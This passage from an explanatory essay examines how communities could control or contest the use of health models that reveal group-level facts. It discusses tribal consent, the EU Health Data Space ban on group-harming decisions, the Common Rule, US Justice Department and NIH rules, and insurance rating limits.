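But a trust or cooperative controls only the records its members contribute. Suppose 3,000 of the clinic's patients join a trust and the trustees refuse the scheduling company. The clinic could still train a model on the other 2,000 records, which would give an estimate of the share with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. To protect the share, the trust would also need a say in how non-members' records are used. The clinic could grant that by contract, promising to release no model without the trustees' approval, but then patients who never joined would be subject to the decisions of trustees they did not choose.

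### Who speaks for the community?

Even though a tribe has an elected government, it is not obvious who should decide about health data. The Navajo Nation's working group on genetics policy includes seats for people from the research review board, a medicine person or spiritual adviser, and three community representatives. The Navajo Nation Council's *Genetics Policy Working Group Mtg Agenda* (2026), for the February meeting, lists the names of the people from the board but leaves the names for the other four seats blank. Experts are probably easier to find than people who can claim to speak for the rest of the community.

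A community vote can still go against the patients who have the condition. Suppose all 600 of them at the clinic want to publish the 12% figure to win funding for treatment, while 60% of the other 4,400 patients want to hide it to avoid stigma. Publication loses by 2,640 votes to 2,360. The 600 will always be a minority, yet they have the most to gain from research and perhaps the most to lose from exposure. A fairer body might reserve seats for them, but anyone who took one would have to do so publicly, revealing their diagnosis. A patients' organisation or a doctor could represent them instead.

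#### Members who disagree

Community consent works best as a condition added to individual consent. If the council approves the model but Ana objects, she should still be able to keep her record out of it. The 12% would remain in the model, but nobody would have used her record against her will.

Consent is harder to settle when a member wants to take part after the council has refused. All of Us, a US government programme that collects health records and DNA from volunteers, faced this problem in its early years. Native Americans living in cities joined as individuals, and tribal leaders objected that nobody had asked their governments. The programme held back those volunteers' data while it consulted the tribes.

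Forbidding Ana to share her record would give the council a lot of power over her and do almost nothing to hide the 12% figure. A more reasonable rule would let her join any study she likes but bar researchers from labelling her data with the community's name. Outsiders could then learn from her data without learning about her neighbours. The rule works less well if her address or DNA makes the community obvious.

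#### Groups without members

A cluster that an algorithm has found, like the dog owners in Wales, has no representative to ask for consent, and it may disappear when someone retrains the model. The model's owner could invite a panel of people who fit the description, but it would then be choosing who approves its own work.

A list of postcodes is easier to handle, because the people who live there share a local government. That government could object if a company offered estimates of a stigmatised disease for its area, or ask to see them first. But it represents residents as voters and taxpayers, so it may care more about house prices than about patients, and might prefer that nobody find out about the contaminated water. Postcodes also split communities, so a minority that makes up 10% of each of five districts could be outvoted in all of them.

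For groups like these, a rule that forbids certain uses has an advantage over consent because it doesn't require a representative to give permission. However, someone still has to notice when a company breaks the rule.

### Europe's ban on decisions that harm groups

Five rules come close to the clinic's problem. One is the European Union's regulation on the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing health records that patients can opt out of. The other four are American: the Common Rule on research ethics, a policy of the All of Us programme, a Justice Department rule on sensitive data, and an NIH notice on generative models.

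| Rule | Does it cover a trained model? | Does it recognise harm to a group? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Health Data Space | Not by name; it bans certain uses of the data | Yes | National health data access bodies |
| Common Rule | No; it covers research on people | Ethics boards may not count later effects of the findings | Federal agencies |
| All of Us policy | Not as such; it covers research with the programme's data | Yes | The programme |
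| Justice Department rule | Only if the model can reproduce the data | No; its purpose is national security | The Justice Department |
| NIH notice | Yes, if it is generative and someone trained it on controlled genomic data | No; its concern is disclosure of the data | NIH |

The European regulation contains the clearest protection for groups. Article 54 bans anyone who obtains health data through the system from using it to make decisions "detrimental to a natural person or a group of natural persons". The ban covers only decisions with legal, social, economic or similarly significant effects. A separate clause forbids using the data to discriminate against people or groups in job offers, loans or insurance, including premiums.

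A national access body can punish misuse by revoking a company's permit, excluding it from the system for up to five years, and fining it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By comparison, an insurer that charged each of the clinic's patients $400 more would take in an extra $2 million a year. People can complain individually or, where relevant, collectively if the misuse affects their rights or interests, so residents would not need a council to act for them.

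The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but the chapter on research and other secondary uses does not apply until 26 March 2029, and its provisions on genetic data do not apply until 2031.

#### Does the ban reach a model?

Suppose a company applies for the clinic's records under the European system, which allows training an algorithm for health research that meets certain conditions. The company would work in a secure computing environment, as Foresight's researchers did, and could download only non-personal data. An access body checking the download might stop a model that had memorised Ana's record, but a model that revealed only the 12% could pass because it would contain nothing about an identifiable person.

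Users of the system must publish their results within 18 months of finishing, and the results must be anonymous. An applicant with an allowed purpose can also ask the access body for a statistic instead of the records, such as the number of patients with a given condition. The regulation therefore treats facts about groups as safe to release, and in some cases requires their release, but it bans the people who obtained the data from using those facts harmfully.

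An insurer that reads the published 12% or buys the finished model has obtained no data through a permit. The ban covers "processing electronic health data obtained via a data permit", and it is unclear whether running a model trained on such data counts. In *D5.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations*, Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) think a neighbouring ban on marketing applies even to anonymous or aggregated data. If the same reasoning holds for insurance, a permit holder could not use the 12% to set premiums. But their guidance is not legally binding, and it still concerns people who got the data through the system.

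The general ban may also not protect residents who have never visited the clinic, because it concerns decisions about people "based on their electronic health data" and the clinic has no data on these residents. The clause on insurance and jobs seems to offer them more protection, since it refers to discrimination on the basis of "the health data obtained", which could be someone else's. However, Andacheh and colleagues say that the clause's concept of discrimination needs further guidance.

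#### Catching a breach

Few applicants would admit that they planned to raise premiums. Andacheh and colleagues expect that access bodies will often learn of a breach only after the harm has happened, through monitoring, the press or the public. They suggest that applicants sign a binding declaration and that officials look for warning signs, such as risk scores that could exclude people from services.

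Those signs would help with a tool that scores individuals, but the clinic's appointment model has an innocent purpose, and its application would look harmless. Access bodies could ask for a property inference test before letting a model out, but the regulation does not specifically require one. Some secure environments already handle models more cautiously than other files. HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes one where moving a trained model between projects requires an output request and an input request.

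### The American rules

The Common Rule governs most US federally funded research on people. Under it, ethics boards must weigh a study's risks against its benefits, but should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. A board could therefore consider whether a model might expose Ana's diagnosis, but probably not whether insurers might later act on the 12%. The rule's last major revision, which took effect in 2018, kept this exclusion.

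There is a good reason for the restriction. Without it, a board could block a study of police violence or vaccine safety because it disliked what politicians might do with the findings. But the restriction also excludes the harm most important to a community from the review. The revised rule leaves room for stricter tribal law, so a board like the Navajo Nation's can consider this harm even though a university's board can't. Research on records without names may also not be reviewed at all.

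All of Us instead bars researchers from using its data for work that stigmatises groups, and a board inside the programme can review doubtful projects and withdraw access. This policy would cover someone who trained a model to rank ethnic groups by addiction. It fits less well when someone builds a model for a harmless purpose and the model reveals a group's addiction rate. The policy also depends on researchers describing their projects honestly, and Bryan Pesta obtained children's genetic data from NIH by describing his project as a study of sex differences.

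The Justice Department's rule took effect on 8 April 2025, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*. It restricts deals that would give China, Russia and other "countries of concern" access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. Unlike most privacy laws, it applies even when the names have been removed. But it covers health records only when they involve more than 10,000 people, so the clinic could sell its 5,000 without breaching the rule. For human genomic data the threshold is 100 people, which the 200 or so Havasupai donors would have exceeded.

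In one of the rule's examples, selling access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health records in its training data can count as selling those records. A chatbot that revealed only the 12% figure would not reproduce any records, so the example does not help the community.

#### The NIH notice

Only NIH's policy deals directly with the model. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on NIH's controlled genomic data, and the model's parameters, as derivatives of the data. Approved researchers may build such a model if NIH has agreed to that use, but they may share it only with other approved researchers and may not keep it when the project ends. The European regulation requires deletion of the records within six months of a permit's expiry but sets no such deadline for a model that has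 already been exported.

NIH describes the restriction as a temporary pause, imposed because models may memorise and leak the underlying data. It took comments until 16 July 2025, according to its *Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, and does not appear to have replaced the restriction since.

The pause protects groups by accident, because outsiders who cannot query a model cannot count how often a disease appears in its output. But approved researchers can still query the model and publish what they find about a group. The notice also does not mention ordinary predictive models like the clinic's.

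A newer draft policy, published by NIH (2025) in December, does mention groups. It covers which data from NIH research should be under controlled access. For data not already on its list, institutions would have to consider whether the information could stigmatise people or "be perceived as causing group harm". Yet NIH suggests that summary results typically need no controls, and the 12% is a summary result. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) asked NIH to address datasets that researchers derive from other data, which might be a way to bring models under the policy. The draft was still under consideration in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School.

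### Rules about the decision itself

All five rules depend on where the information came from or who holds it. A law can instead forbid the harmful decision. In the US market for individual health insurance, premiums may vary only by age, family size, tobacco use and area, and the areas are usually whole counties or larger. An insurer in that market generally could not single out the clinic's community for higher premiums, whether the 12% figure came from a model, a newspaper or a guess.

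Such a law would also protect residents who were never in the data, and nobody would have to prove that a model leaked. This makes it the strongest remedy for the insurance example, but it helps less with other harms. Life insurers follow looser rules, and no law can stop neighbours from avoiding people. Some communities would also object to outsiders learning the figure at all, as the Havasupai objected to research on their origins even though it did not raise anyone's premiums.

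Cofone and colleagues favour an approach between these two, in which privacy law sets standards according to the risk that data pose to individuals or groups, whether or not anyone is identifiable. They acknowledge a concern, raised by the legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey, that such a law could apply too broadly and make public data less useful. Covering every group statistic would be unworkable, since almost any dataset contains thousands of them. A law would be much easier to apply if it covered only a short list of decisions, such as hiring, lending and insurance.

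### Can these controls block research that communities need?

The Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research in 2002, and its working group was still discussing a genetics policy in February 2026. Genetic tests and treatments may work less well for people whose DNA is missing from research, so the moratorium that protected the tribe may also have left Navajo patients with worse medical care.

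Permits take time as well. Under the European regulation, an access body has three months to decide on a complete application, the organisation that holds the data has three months to hand it over, and the access body normally has two more to make it available. The process can therefore take eight months, or 14 with the extensions the regulation allows. If the clinic's patients are drinking contaminated water, more of them may fall ill in the meantime. Public health agencies can get a decision only one month sooner.

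A community body could also block research for bad reasons. Council members might hide the 12% figure to protect local businesses or avoid embarrassment. Outsiders would struggle to challenge them, since the council could say the decision belonged to the community.

The best reply is that a body with real authority can approve some research and refuse the rest. During the genetics moratorium, the Navajo board approved a long-running study of mothers and children exposed to uranium from old mines, which addressed a question the tribe wanted answered. In Arizona, the new policy is meant to give tribes more access to health data as well as more control over it. A tribe has as much reason to complain when it cannot get figures about its own members as when those figures leak. Debbie Johnston, the health department's director, said the policy "supports greater access to information that can improve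 health outcomes for Tribal communities".

Researchers who refuse to share control with a community can block research too. When the Havasupai banished Arizona State's staff, they also ended any chance of further diabetes research with the university. People who expect a say in the results have less reason to exclude researchers.

Limits on use interfere with research less than limits on access, because scientists can still find and publish the 12% figure. The clinic's community could combine the two. Its council could give public health researchers standing permission to study the water, with a deadline for objections so that the research isn't delayed if no one responds. It could also require separate approval before a company receives a model. If the council tried to suppress a finding that affected patients' health, they could appeal to an independent doctor or ombudsman.
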